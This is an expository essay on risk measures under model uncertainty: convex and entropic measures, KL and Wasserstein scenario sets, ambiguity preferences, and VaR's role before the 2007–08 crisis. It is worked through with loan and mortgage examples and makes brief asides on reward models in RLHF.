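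If an empty position has zero risk, any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply the third. A convex measure that is not positively homogeneous therefore cannot be subadditive. An owner could then once again lower the measured risk by splitting a position between two accounts, so a supervisor would have to apply the measure to the owner's combined holdings.

### A worst case with penalties

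With finitely many states, Föllmer and Schied show that every convex risk measure has the form

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q}\,\big\{E_Q[L] - \varphi(Q)\big\}$$

where $Q$ runs over all probability models and $\varphi$ is a penalty function, which may take the value infinity. Conversely, any such formula with a finite value for $\rho(0)$ defines a convex risk measure. Several penalty functions can give the same measure, and the smallest of them is

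$$\varphi(Q) = \sup_{K \in \mathcal{A}} E_Q[K]$$

This is the largest expected loss under $Q$ of any position in the acceptance set $\mathcal{A}$. If a supervisor accepts positions that would lose a lot on average under $Q$, the supervisor evidently doesn't take $Q$ very seriously, and $Q$ has a large penalty.

The proof is close to the one for coherent measures. Since $L - \rho(L)$ is acceptable, its expected loss under any $Q$ is at most $\varphi(Q)$, so $E_Q[L] - \varphi(Q) \le \rho(L)$. For the other direction, take any $m < \rho(L)$, so that $L - m$ lies outside the acceptance set. That set is still closed and convex, so a flat surface separates it from $L - m$, and monotonicity again lets us rescale the weights into a probability model $Q$. We get a constant $b$ with

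$$E_Q[K] \le b < E_Q[L] - m \quad \text{for every } K \in \mathcal{A}$$

In the coherent case, we could replace $b$ with zero by scaling up $K$, but without homogeneity $b$ may have to be positive. The smallest $b$ that satisfies the left-hand inequality is $\varphi(Q)$, so $E_Q[L] - \varphi(Q) > m$. Since $m$ can be as close to $\rho(L)$ as we like, this completes the proof.

The same argument shows why a coherent measure allows only two penalties, zero and infinity. If some acceptable position has a positive expected loss under $Q$, then all its positive multiples are acceptable too, so $\varphi(Q)$ is infinite. Otherwise, $\varphi(Q)$ is zero, because the zero position is acceptable and has no loss. The scenario set consists of the models with zero penalty.

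Krätschmer (2007), in *On σ−additive robust representation of convex risk measures for unbounded financial positions*, describes the penalty as a way for an investor with several possible market models to account for misspecification. But the theorem does not tie the penalty to plausibility, so someone who wants it to express doubt has to choose it accordingly.

### The entropic risk measure

One natural choice is to penalise a model in proportion to its KL divergence from the reference model $P$. For $\theta > 0$, the entropic risk measure is

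$$\rho_\theta(L) = \sup_{Q}\left\{E_Q[L] - \frac{1}{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\right\}$$

A larger $\theta$ makes the penalty smaller and the measure more cautious. To find the worst model, consider the "tilted" model, which multiplies each state's probability by $e^{\theta L}$ and rescales:

$$Q^*(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)\, e^{\theta L(\omega)}}{E_P[e^{\theta L}]}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the loss in each state as

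$$L(\omega) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P[e^{\theta L}] + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{Q^*(\omega)}{P(\omega)}$$

Now average this over any model $Q$ and subtract the penalty. The terms in $P$ cancel, which leaves

$$E_Q[L] - \frac{1}{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P[e^{\theta L}] - \frac{1}{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q = Q^*$. So the tilted model is the worst one, and

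$$\rho_\theta(L) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P[e^{\theta L}]$$

(The same algebra solves the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, with the starting policy in place of $P$ and reward in place of loss.)

For the loan of 100 with a 4% default rate, take $\theta = 0.05$. Default multiplies the weight of its state by $e^5 \approx 148.4$, so

$$\rho_{0.05}(L) = 20\,\log(0.04 \times 148.4 + 0.96) \approx 38.6$$

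The worst-case default probability is $5.94/6.90$, or about 86%. Under that model, the expected loss is 86.1 and the penalty is 47.5, so the difference is again 38.6.

If the bank lends 200 to the same borrower, the measure rises to about 135.6, 3.5 times its previous value, because doubling the loan doubles the expected loss under every model but leaves the penalties unchanged. The 86% model alone now gives $172.2 - 47.5 = 124.7$, and a more pessimistic model, with a default probability of 99.9%, gives the full 135.6.

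| $\theta$ | Risk of a loan of 100 | Worst-case default probability | Risk of a loan of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 10.2% | 22.8 |
| 0.02 | 11.4 | 23.5% | 57.3 |
| 0.05 | 38.6 | 86.1% | 135.6 |
| 0.1 | 67.8 | 99.9% | 167.8 |

The third column is for the smaller loan, of 100. That loan's risk approaches its expected loss of 4 as $\theta$ falls towards zero, and approaches its largest possible loss, 100, as $\theta$ grows.

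The measure also limits the size of the loan at 15% interest, which a coherent measure could accept at any size. With $\theta = 0.01$ and a reference default rate of 4%, a loan of 100 needs no capital, a loan of 200 needs 0.7, a loan of 300 needs about 35, and a loan of 1,000 needs about 678. These figures have little to do with liquidity, since the formula doesn't include the number of buyers. The liquidity argument is a reason to let risk grow faster than size, but not a reason to choose the KL penalty in particular.

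The parameter $\theta$ is measured in units of one over money, so a bank that moves its books from euros to cents has to divide $\theta$ by 100 to keep its capital requirement the same. A developer has the same problem with rewards. In the example with a penalty of 8 points, multiplying all the reward models' scores by ten makes A worth 8 and B worth 58. Training then switches from A to B, even though both models still rank the answers as before.

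### A penalty or a cap

A developer or a bank could also use the KL divergence to exclude models, by taking the worst expected loss over all models whose divergence from $P$ is at most some cap $h$. This measure is coherent. Föllmer and Knispel show that it equals

$$\min_{\theta > 0}\left\{\frac{h}{\theta} + \rho_\theta(L)\right\}$$

unless the cap is so loose that the worst model makes the largest loss certain. For a given loss, then, the cap picks out the same worst model as some penalty. But the matching $\theta$ depends on the loss, and the two measures behave very differently when a bank makes many loans.

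The entropic measure is additive over independent positions, so two independent loans of 100 have a risk of 77.2 at $\theta = 0.05$, much less than the 135.6 for lending 200 to one borrower. But the risk per loan is still 38.6 with 1,000 such loans. A cap of $h = 2.37$, which allows the 86% default rate for a single loan, gives that loan a risk of 86.1. For 1,000 loans, the capped measure is only about 5.4 per loan, and it falls towards 4 as the bank adds more.

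KL divergence adds up over independent loans. With a thousand loans, raising the default rate on all of them incurs a thousand times the penalty of raising it on one, but it also adds a thousand times as much expected loss, so the worst-case rate is the same as for a single loan. A fixed cap on divergence has to cover all the loans together, so the rate on each can rise only a little.

The entropic measure is right not to lower the capital per loan as the bank pools more loans, because pooling gives no protection against a default rate of 10% on every loan. For 1,000 loans, a model with that rate has a divergence of about 33.5 from the reference model, far above the cap, so a bank that keeps its cap fixed as it grows excludes an error that it has good reason to fear. With a penalty and $\theta = 0.01$, the worst-case default rate stays near 10% however many loans there are. However, the penalty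 reduces the capital to only 6.6 per loan, and the bank would lose about 10 per loan if the rate were 10%.

### Normal losses and heavy tails

If the loss follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the entropic measure is

$$\rho_\theta(L) = \mu + \frac{\theta}{2}\sigma^2$$

The tilted model raises the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu + \theta\sigma^2$ and leaves the variance unchanged. The penalty subtracts half of that increase, which leaves $\mu + \theta\sigma^2/2$. Doubling the position doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

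This formula is a poor approximation for lopsided losses. The loan has a mean loss of 4 and a variance of 384, so the formula gives 13.6 at $\theta = 0.05$, about a third of the correct 38.6. The formula also breaks monotonicity outside the normal case. The free lottery ticket from earlier has a variance of 99, and the formula gives it a risk of about 1.5. Under the entropic measure, the ticket's risk is −0.2, so it requires no capital.

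The entropic measure has the opposite problem with heavy tails. Suppose the chance of losing more than $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. The mean loss is 1.5, the variance is finite, and the 95% ES is about 4.1. But $e^{\theta x}$ grows faster than any power of $x$, so $E_P[e^{\theta L}]$ and the entropic risk are infinite for every positive $\theta$.

The dual form gives some intuition for this. A rival model can move a small probability $\varepsilon$ to losses near some huge $x$. This adds about $\varepsilon x$ to the expected loss, but the divergence grows only like $3\varepsilon\log x$. However small $\theta$ is, the extra loss exceeds the penalty once $x$ is large enough.

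In practice, losses usually have some limit, but then the limit determines the value of the measure. If losses stop at 1,000, the measure at $\theta = 0.05$ is about 587, and if they stop at 2,000, it is about 1,545. In the first case, nearly all the risk comes from an event with a probability of one in a billion, which no bank could estimate from data. ES is nearly the same in both cases. Krätschmer notes that returns on risky assets often have heavy tails, so this is a serious limitation for finance. It matters less for a reward model whose scores stay within a narrow range.

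### Taste for risk or doubt about the model

Economists knew the entropic formula long before anyone used it for capital requirements. Suppose a person values an amount of money $x$ at $u(x) = -e^{-\theta x}$. This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning the person's choices between gambles don't depend on wealth. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the person likes just as much. For an uncertain loss $L$, it is a sure loss $m$ that satisfies $e^{\theta m} = E_P[e^{\theta L}]$. Solving for $m$ gives $\rho_\theta(L)$.

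Föllmer and Knispel credit Bruno de Finetti with a converse. If a monotone, cash-additive risk measure is also the certainty equivalent for some continuous, strictly increasing utility function, it must be either an entropic measure or the expected loss.

We can therefore read the figure of 38.6 in two ways. The bank might be sure that the default rate is 4%, but dislike large losses so much that it would pay 38.6 to get rid of the loan. Or it might care only about expected losses, but be unsure about the 4%.

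The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of doubt on this formula in 2001. In their "multiplier preferences", which Strzalecki (2011) analyses in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, a person has a best guess $P$ and ranks acts by

$$\min_{Q}\left\{E_Q[u(f)] + \frac{1}{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\right\}$$

where $f$ is an act and $u$ is a utility function. (Economists usually write $\theta$ for what is $1/\theta$ here, so their $\theta$ measures trust in the best guess.)

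Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow a general penalty:

$$\min_{Q}\big\{E_Q[u(f)] + \varphi(Q)\big\}$$

In these "variational preferences", $u$ represents the person's attitude to risk and $\varphi$ their attitude to ambiguity, the economists' name for model uncertainty. Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst case is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite. Variational preferences require only a weaker form of certainty-independence. If both acts are mixed with the same constant outcome, changing the constant's share can change which act the person prefers, but replacing it with a different constant at the same share cannot. Preferences may therefore depend on the size of the stakes. This matches the change in finance, where dropping homogeneity allows risk to grow out of proportion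 to the size of a position.

Strzalecki shows that adding one axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out the KL penalty. Under this principle, a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on what happens in states where they give the same outcome.

If every choice involves the same kind of uncertainty, an observer cannot tell whether a person's caution comes from risk aversion or from doubt about the model. Strzalecki's 2007 working version describes one person who has CARA utility and fully trusts the reference model, and another who is risk-neutral but doubts the model. If their parameters match, they always make the same choices.

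An experimenter can tell the CARA person from the doubter with Ellsberg's two urns, one with a known mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. Suppose a bet pays 100 on red, and the reference model gives red a probability of one half in both urns. With $\theta = 0.05$, the CARA person values the bet at about 13.7 for either urn. The doubter values it at 50 for the known urn, where there is no reason to doubt the model, and at about 13.7 for the unknown urn. The experimenter can work out $\theta$ from the difference between the doubter's two values.

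The distinction has mattered in macroeconomics. Thomas Tallarini explained the returns on shares and safe bonds with a model of a representative consumer, but he had to give the consumer a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption grows in the model. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on this work, quotes Robert Lucas's objection that nobody has found risk aversion that high in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages for risky jobs.

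In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) reinterpret the risk-aversion coefficient as a measure of doubt about the model of consumption growth. They calibrate it by how often someone with the available data would confuse the reference model with the worst-case model. At plausible error rates, doubt accounts for much of what had looked like extreme risk aversion. The two growth models, which had needed quite different coefficients, give almost the same asset prices when calibrated to the same error rate.

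This test is useful for the loan too. Suppose the bank has a record of 50 similar borrowers. For $\theta = 0.01$ the worst-case default rate is 10.2%, and someone who used the record to choose between that rate and 4% would be wrong about 19% of the time, so this much doubt seems reasonable. For $\theta = 0.05$ the worst case is 86%, and a record of just three borrowers would cut the error to about 3%. This makes $\theta = 0.05$ hard to defend as a statement of doubt, although it could still accurately describe how much the bank dislikes losing 100.

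The two readings also call for different remedies. If the 38.6 reflects doubt, the bank can reduce it by collecting data on borrowers, and a developer in the same position can collect more human judgements. If it reflects a preference for safety, better data will help only if it changes the 4%, and the bank should buy insurance or make smaller loans.

### Several models, all of them approximate

Multiplier preferences start from one reference model, but Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from several, such as the rival climate models a policymaker might consult. They call these models "structured" because each has some scientific or practical motivation, and they assume the decision maker suspects that all of them are wrong. Every other probability model is "unstructured", and its penalty depends on its distance from the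 nearest structured model.

With a KL penalty, the measure is easy to compute. We calculate the entropic risk under each structured model and take the largest. With $\theta = 0.01$ and candidate default rates of 2%, 4% and 10%, the loan's entropic risks are 3.4, 6.6 and 15.9, so the measure is 15.9. The largest expected loss among the candidates is 10, and the extra 5.9 allows for the possibility that none of them is right. As $\theta$ falls to zero, this allowance disappears and the measure becomes the largest expected loss among the candidates.

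Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the list of models as given rather than inferring it from a person's choices. This suits a supervisor or developer, who has candidate models but no record of preferences. But someone has to draw up the list as well as choose $\theta$.

A KL penalty can't make up for every omission from the list, because it is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event with probability 0 under the reference model. If a bank's only model gives the borrower a 100% chance of repaying, the entropic risk of the loan is 0 for every $\theta$. Similarly, if a developer's reference model puts all its probability on one reward function, no choice of $\theta$ will hedge against that reward being wrong.

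## Does the set of models cover the errors that matter?

The axioms don't determine which models belong in the scenario set, so people usually start from a reference model and use the risk measure to define a set around it. Whatever the reference model leaves out is then missing from the set too.

### What the reference model rules out

Consider an invented bank with 100 in mortgages and a model of next year's house prices.

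| Outcome | Fall in average price | Loss | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prices | 0% | 1 | 90% |
| Slump in one region | 5% | 5 | 10% |
| Nationwide fall | 30% | 40 | 0% |

The last probability is zero because the bank's thirty years of data contain no nationwide fall. The 95% ES is 5, since regional slumps make up all of the worst 5% of cases. The scenario set of ES lets each probability rise by up to a factor of 20, but a probability of zero stays zero. The entropic measure also gives the nationwide fall no weight, and it stays below 5 however large $\theta$ is.

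A model $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Every model in the ES scenario set meets this condition, and so does every model with a finite KL penalty. Someone might have questioned a risk figure of zero, but the bank's figure of 5 looks prudent because it is more than three times the expected loss of 1.4.

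The bank could give the nationwide fall a small probability and lower that of the stable outcome by the same amount. At a probability of one in 10,000, ES rises only from 5 to 5.07, while the entropic measure with $\theta = 0.3$ rises from 1.7 to 9.6. At one in a million, the entropic measure rises only to 2.0. Thirty years of data cannot distinguish these two probabilities. They don't even rule out a probability of 9.5% a year, at which thirty years without a nationwide fall would still happen about 5% of the time.

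Absolute continuity also causes trouble in models that allow for a crash. Many pricing models are diffusions, in which a price moves continuously and fluctuates at a rate set by its volatility. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out that every model at a finite KL divergence from a diffusion has the same volatility as the diffusion. This is because volatility can be calculated exactly from a continuously observed path, so if two models have different volatilities, each assigns zero probability to the other's paths. A trader who is unsure about volatility therefore cannot represent that uncertainty with a KL penalty.

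### Deciding under a set of models

So far the bank has only measured a fixed position. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses the scenario set to choose between actions:

$$\min_{x} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the action and $L(x)$ is the resulting loss. For any fixed $x$, the inner part is a coherent risk measure, so DRO minimises such a measure. Suppose the bank can insure its mortgages for a premium of 2.5, and then loses 2.5 whatever happens to house prices. Under the reference model alone, it should not insure, because its expected loss without insurance is only 1.4. Under DRO, whether it should insure depends on $\mathcal{Q}$.

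### Reweighting the outcomes

The earlier cap $h$ on KL divergence defines a KL ball of radius $h$ around the reference model. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) measure model risk as the largest expected loss over a divergence ball around an estimated distribution. The KL ball covers errors in the probabilities of outcomes that the reference model allows, including errors that no change in the model's parameters would produce.

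*Robust risk measurement and model risk* (Glasserman and Xu, 2014) looks for the worst error that a deviation from a baseline model could cause, under a constraint on how plausible the deviation is. When the constraint is on KL divergence, the worst model is the exponential tilt from the entropic measure. Finding it takes little computation, because a bank that has already simulated 100,000 scenarios can reuse them, with more weight on those with larger losses. The weights also show where the model is most vulnerable. But reweighting cannot add a scenario that the simulation never produced.

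A statistician can set the radius so that the ball contains the models that a test on the data would not reject. For three outcomes and thirty independent years, the usual large-sample rule at the 95% level gives a radius of about 0.1. Under the worst model in that ball, the chance of a regional slump is about 26% instead of 10%, and the expected loss rises to 2.0, so the bank does not insure. The confidence level is a convention, but the assumption of independent years is harder to defend because housing slumps tend to last several years.

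The blind spot comes from the order of the two models in the divergence. If we cap $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ at 0.1 instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, the nationwide fall can have a probability of up to 9.5%, the same figure as from the thirty-year record, and the worst expected loss is 5.1. This version of the divergence measures how badly $Q$ fits data that look like $P$, and a model can fit such data fairly well while allowing for something they don't contain. But the extra probability can go to any outcome, however bad, so this loss depends heavily on the largest loss that someone thought to include in the table.

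### Moving the outcomes

A Wasserstein ball measures how far probability has to move. Let $c(x, y)$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from outcome $x$ to outcome $y$. The distance between two models is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{x, y} \pi(x, y)\, c(x, y)$$

where $\pi(x, y)$ is the probability moved from $x$ to $y$. The ball contains every model within a distance $\delta$ of the reference model. Since probability can move to outcomes that the reference model rules out, the ball is not limited by absolute continuity.

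It may seem hopeless to search over all these models, but Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst case reduces to a problem in one variable:

$$\sup_{W(P,Q) \le \delta} E_Q[L] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda\delta + E_P\Big[\max_{y}\big(L(y) - \lambda\, c(X, y)\big)\Big]\right\}$$

We can read $\lambda$ as a penalty per unit of distance. For each outcome $X$ of the reference model, the formula takes the largest value, over all outcomes $y$, of the loss at $y$ minus $\lambda$ times the distance from $X$ to $y$.

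For the mortgages, let the cost be the difference in the average price fall, in percentage points, and let $\delta = 1$. Moving probability from a regional slump to a nationwide fall covers 25 points and adds 35 to the loss, or 1.4 per point, which is the highest rate available. The worst model therefore moves a probability of 0.04 this way. This raises the expected loss from 1.4 to 2.8, so the bank insures.

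The cost function matters as much as the radius. Suppose the bank squares the distances, also a standard choice, and again sets the limit at 1. Squaring penalizes long moves heavily. The worst model now moves 4% of the probability from stable prices to a regional slump and leaves the probability of a nationwide fall at zero, even though the ball still contains models in which prices fall nationwide. The expected loss under the worst model is only 1.56, so the bank doesn't insure.

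Data can also help set the radius here, by pairing each observed outcome with an outcome of the baseline model and averaging the transport cost over the pairs. Blanchet and Murthy note that any such pairing gives an upper bound on the distance, so a poor pairing makes the ball too large but never too small. This works if the data represent the truth, so the problem of the missing nationwide fall remains.

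### Lists and posteriors

A bank can also list stress scenarios, treat each in turn as certain and take the largest loss, much as SPAN does. The list can include events that have never happened, and a supervisor can read it and object to it, which is much harder with a radius of 0.1. But the list covers only what the bank imagined, and the method doesn't determine how severe the scenarios should be. If the nationwide fall is on the list, the mortgages need 40, or 14 if the bank counts only 35% of the loss, as SPAN does for extreme moves.

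A Bayesian can average over models by giving each a prior weight and updating the weights on the data. Suppose a rival model gives the nationwide fall a 2% chance each year and keeps the other two outcomes in the same proportion. If its prior weight is 10%, thirty years without a fall reduce the weight to 5.7%. The averaged model then gives the fall a probability of about 0.11%, and the 95% ES is 5.8. With a prior weight of 50%, ES is 9.9. With a prior weight of zero, ES stays at 5 unless a fall happens and someone rewrites the model.

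A posterior can also define a scenario set, for example the smallest group of models that holds 95% of the weight. In the case with a 10% prior, one model alone holds slightly less than 95%, so the set includes both. It would still include both after two more quiet years, but after ten it would exclude the only model that allows for the fall.

*Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) studies measures that depend only on which events a model gives zero probability. Under a strong continuity condition, the measure computed from the prior-weighted average model equals the worst case over a family of such measures, excluding models that the prior gives no weight. ES is not in this class because it also depends on the probabilities of the other events.

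Here are the results for the insurance decision.

| Scenario set | Chance of a nationwide fall in the worst model | Worst expected loss | Insure for 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 0% | 1.4 | No |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0% | 2.0 | No |
| KL ball with the models swapped, radius 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.1 | Yes |
| Wasserstein ball, plain distance, limit 1 | 4% | 2.8 | Yes |
| Wasserstein ball, squared distance, limit 1 | 0% | 1.6 | No |
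| Bayesian average, 10% prior on the rival | 0.1% | 1.4 | No |
| Three stress scenarios | 100% | 40 | Yes |

Every row starts from the same thirty years of data, and none looks unreasonable to me, except perhaps the last.

### Models that agree on everything the market can check

Derivatives traders can narrow their choice of models unusually well because they can observe the market prices of many simple options. Cont (2006), in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, uses those prices to build a measure of model uncertainty. Relying on a wrong model can lose a bank money, as in March 1997, when Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that it had lost $83 million because an internal model had overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates.

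The method starts with a set of pricing models that all reproduce the market prices of some benchmark options to within the gap between buying and selling prices. The bank then uses each model to price a less common contract. The uncertainty is the highest price minus the lowest. It is zero for a contract that the bank can replicate exactly with benchmark options at known prices, even if the contract's market risk is large.

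Cont compares two models of a share price. The price can jump in one and moves continuously in the other, where its volatility depends on time and the current price. Both models give the same prices for all ordinary call options with maturities between 0.1 and 1 year and strikes within 10% of the current price. But they give different prices for a knock-out call, which becomes worthless if the share price reaches a barrier. The call is worth 2.73 in the continuous model and 1.63 in the jump model, so the uncertainty is about 40% of the higher price. No amount of extra data on the ordinary options in that range would show which price is right.

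A second version of the method admits models that misprice the benchmarks, but subtracts each model's pricing error from the price it gives. This is a convex measure with the pricing error as its penalty. At least one model must still fit the benchmarks to keep the measure consistent with the market.

Cont does not require the models to be absolutely continuous with respect to a common reference model, an assumption he calls "actually quite restrictive". He also rejects Bayesian averaging for this purpose, because few people have any experience of assigning prior weights to jumps and to changing volatility, and because a risk manager cares more about how wrong a price could be than about the best prediction. Someone still has to choose which models to calibrate. Cont thinks this is easier for options than in macroeconomics, because the market has settled on a group of standard models for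 each type of asset.

### Standard models in calm and in crisis

*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) calculates daily 99% VaR using six methods common in the industry. Some estimate risk directly from past returns, others adjust volatility to recent market movements, and one fits a special distribution to extreme returns. All six use the previous 1,000 trading days. For each day, the paper divides the highest of the six figures by the lowest to measure how much the methods disagree.

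The ratio for the S&P 500 index averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012. It peaked at 9.52 in the crash of 1987 and at 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007, when the ratio for the insurer AIG peaked at 13.89. The ratio for the index never went much above 2 in the milder recessions of 1990 and 2001.

The crisis figures are for the single worst day, so comparing them with the overall average exaggerates the contrast. Danielsson and colleagues also compared averages, using 1,000 random portfolios of large financial companies. The ratio was significantly higher in the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008 than in the year before each one. Part of the increase occurs because some of the methods react to a jump in volatility much faster than others.

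A bank also could not simply adopt the most cautious method, because none of the six always gave the highest figure. It could take the highest figure each day, but this adds little in calm periods, when the methods agree and banks build up the positions that later lose money. That agreement has little to do with accuracy. The researchers suggest that the industry chose the methods for their performance in normal times and would probably have dropped any that sharply disagreed with the rest. All six also use the same four years of data, while a typical developed country has a financial crisis about once in 43 years. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about a crisis.

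Switching from VaR to ES did not narrow the gap. With 97.5% ES and overlapping ten-day returns, the average ratio for the index was 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlapping returns, in which each unusual day appears ten times.

### What a larger set costs

Making the set larger helps only if the added models cover the errors that matter. The bank can increase the radius of its ordinary KL ball without limit, but the worst expected loss on the mortgages will never exceed 5.

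A larger Wasserstein ball does include the nationwide fall, but it would lead the bank to overpay for insurance. With plain distances and a radius of 5 points, the worst expected loss is about 8.2, so the bank would pay a premium of 8 to insure the mortgages. If the reference model is right, that premium exceeds the expected loss by 6.6 a year for every 100 lent. Even if the rival model with a 2% chance of a nationwide fall is right, the expected loss is only about 2.2. A bank that cannot buy insurance would have to charge its borrowers more or stop lending to them, and people who could have repaid would go without a mortgage.

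Tail measures make this worse. Suppose the bank measures Wasserstein distance in units of loss and takes the largest ES over the ball. In the worst model, all of the allowed change can fall in the worst 5% of cases, so each unit of radius adds 20 to the 95% ES. *A note on robust convex risk measures* (Righi, 2024) derives closed forms for convex measures over Wasserstein balls, so the calculation is not the obstacle.

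As the set of models grows, very different actions are eventually assigned the same risk. If the set contains every model, a loan with a 0.1% chance of default has the same risk as one with a 50% chance, since both could lose everything. Cont describes a similar problem with option prices. If the set contains every pricing model that fits a given view of what can happen, the range of prices is sometimes as wide as it would be if the only requirement were no arbitrage. A range that wide is useless to someone who has to quote a price. Requiring the models to match the prices of benchmark options narrows it.

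A more targeted approach is to widen the set only where knowledge is missing. *Bounding Wrong Way Risk in CVA Calculation* does this for contracts with a counterparty that might default. The counterparty may become more likely to default just when it owes the most. The method keeps the separate models of market prices and default fixed, and varies only the dependence between them.

The same idea applies to the earlier pair of loans, which had a 95% ES of 103.2 with independent defaults. If the bank trusts the 4% default rate for each loan but knows nothing about the dependence, the worst case is that both borrowers always default together. ES then rises to 160, and diversification no longer has any benefit. *Bounding Wrong Way Risk in CVA Calculation* finds that this kind of worst case can also be too pessimistic, and limits it with a KL constraint around a baseline. The bank must then choose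 a radius again, but now for a specific error, which is getting the dependence between defaults wrong.

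## What failed in 2007 and 2008?

In the decade before the crisis, supervisors let the largest banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital their trading positions needed. When the market for US mortgage securities collapsed in 2007, several of those banks lost far more than the capital they had calculated. Many critics blamed VaR, and regulators eventually chose ES to replace it. But any risk measure gives a low figure if the model behind it leaves out the loss, so it matters how much of the failure came from the measure and how much from the models.

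### The rule in force

VaR spread through banking after the stock market crash of October 1987. According to *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), the chairman of JP Morgan asked in 1989 for a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly, and the bank became an early user of VaR. Supervisors followed in the 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, let banks choose between a standard formula and their own models in the *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). The rule had to take effect by the end of 1997.

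A bank that chose its own model had to calculate the 99% VaR of its trading positions over ten days, from at least a year of data. Its basic capital requirement on day $t$ was

$$\max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\; \frac{k}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\right\}$$

where the multiplier $k$ was at least three. Banks could estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying a one-day VaR by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so a bank with a steady one-day VaR of 1 needed capital of about 9.5.

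The multiplier allowed for errors in the model, and it looks generous. If losses are normally distributed, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, and three times that is about 7 standard deviations. A ten-day loss of that size would occur about once in 27 billion years.

Banks also had to backtest their models by comparing past forecasts with what then happened. An exception is a day on which a bank loses more than its one-day VaR. The Committee sorted banks into green, yellow and red zones by the number of exceptions in 250 trading days.

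| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

If exceptions are independent, a correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years and reaches the red zone in about one year in 4,000. The test is much weaker at catching bad models. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, the bank stays in the green zone in 44% of years. The test also ignores the size of each exception, so a loss of fifty times VaR counts the same as a loss slightly above it.

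Artzner and colleagues showed in a 1999 paper that VaR is not subadditive. The Committee kept VaR when it revised the Amendment in 2005. Basel II, the next version of the international capital rules, also left the treatment of trading positions unchanged.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The firm's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

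*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the correct figure for a loss of 25 standard deviations, which is once in $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years if daily losses are normally distributed. Under the same assumption, a loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of eight about once in 6 trillion years. A once-in-100,000-years loss is only about 5.4 standard deviations from the mean.

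Real losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which can make a loss 25 standard deviations above the mean far more likely. For the heavy-tailed loss from earlier, which exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, such a loss occurs about once in 50 years of trading days. Dowd and colleagues argue that heavier tails make no practical difference, because the probability would still be negligible if it were $10^{100}$ times higher than under the normal distribution, but that is not true of every heavy tail. Volatility also tends to stay high once it has risen, so several such days in a row are less surprising than they would be if daily losses were independent.

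Either way, the remark is stronger evidence of a bad model than of bad luck at Goldman. Nassim Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event. If someone had been 99.9999% sure that losses were normally distributed, and had given the remaining probability to the heavy-tailed distribution above, then after a single loss of ten standard deviations, Bayes' rule would put the probability of the normal model below one in 100 trillion.

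*It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* (Kay, 2015) reports that Viniar's successor made a similar remark in January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc. He called Goldman's experience a "twenty standard deviation" occurrence. The central bank had limited the franc's rise against the euro for more than three years, so recent data were a poor guide to what would happen once it stopped.

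The Swiss bank UBS is a better test of the capital rule, because the rule applied to banks' own trading positions and Viniar was talking about a hedge fund.

### How UBS lost $21.7 billion on positions with no VaR

UBS packaged mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools securities and divides the payments from them into layers, with the lowest layers taking the first losses. The top layer, called "super senior", loses money only after all the others have been wiped out. If it starts to take losses once the pool has lost 40%, a pool loss of 35% doesn't affect it, but a loss of 60% wipes out a third of its value.

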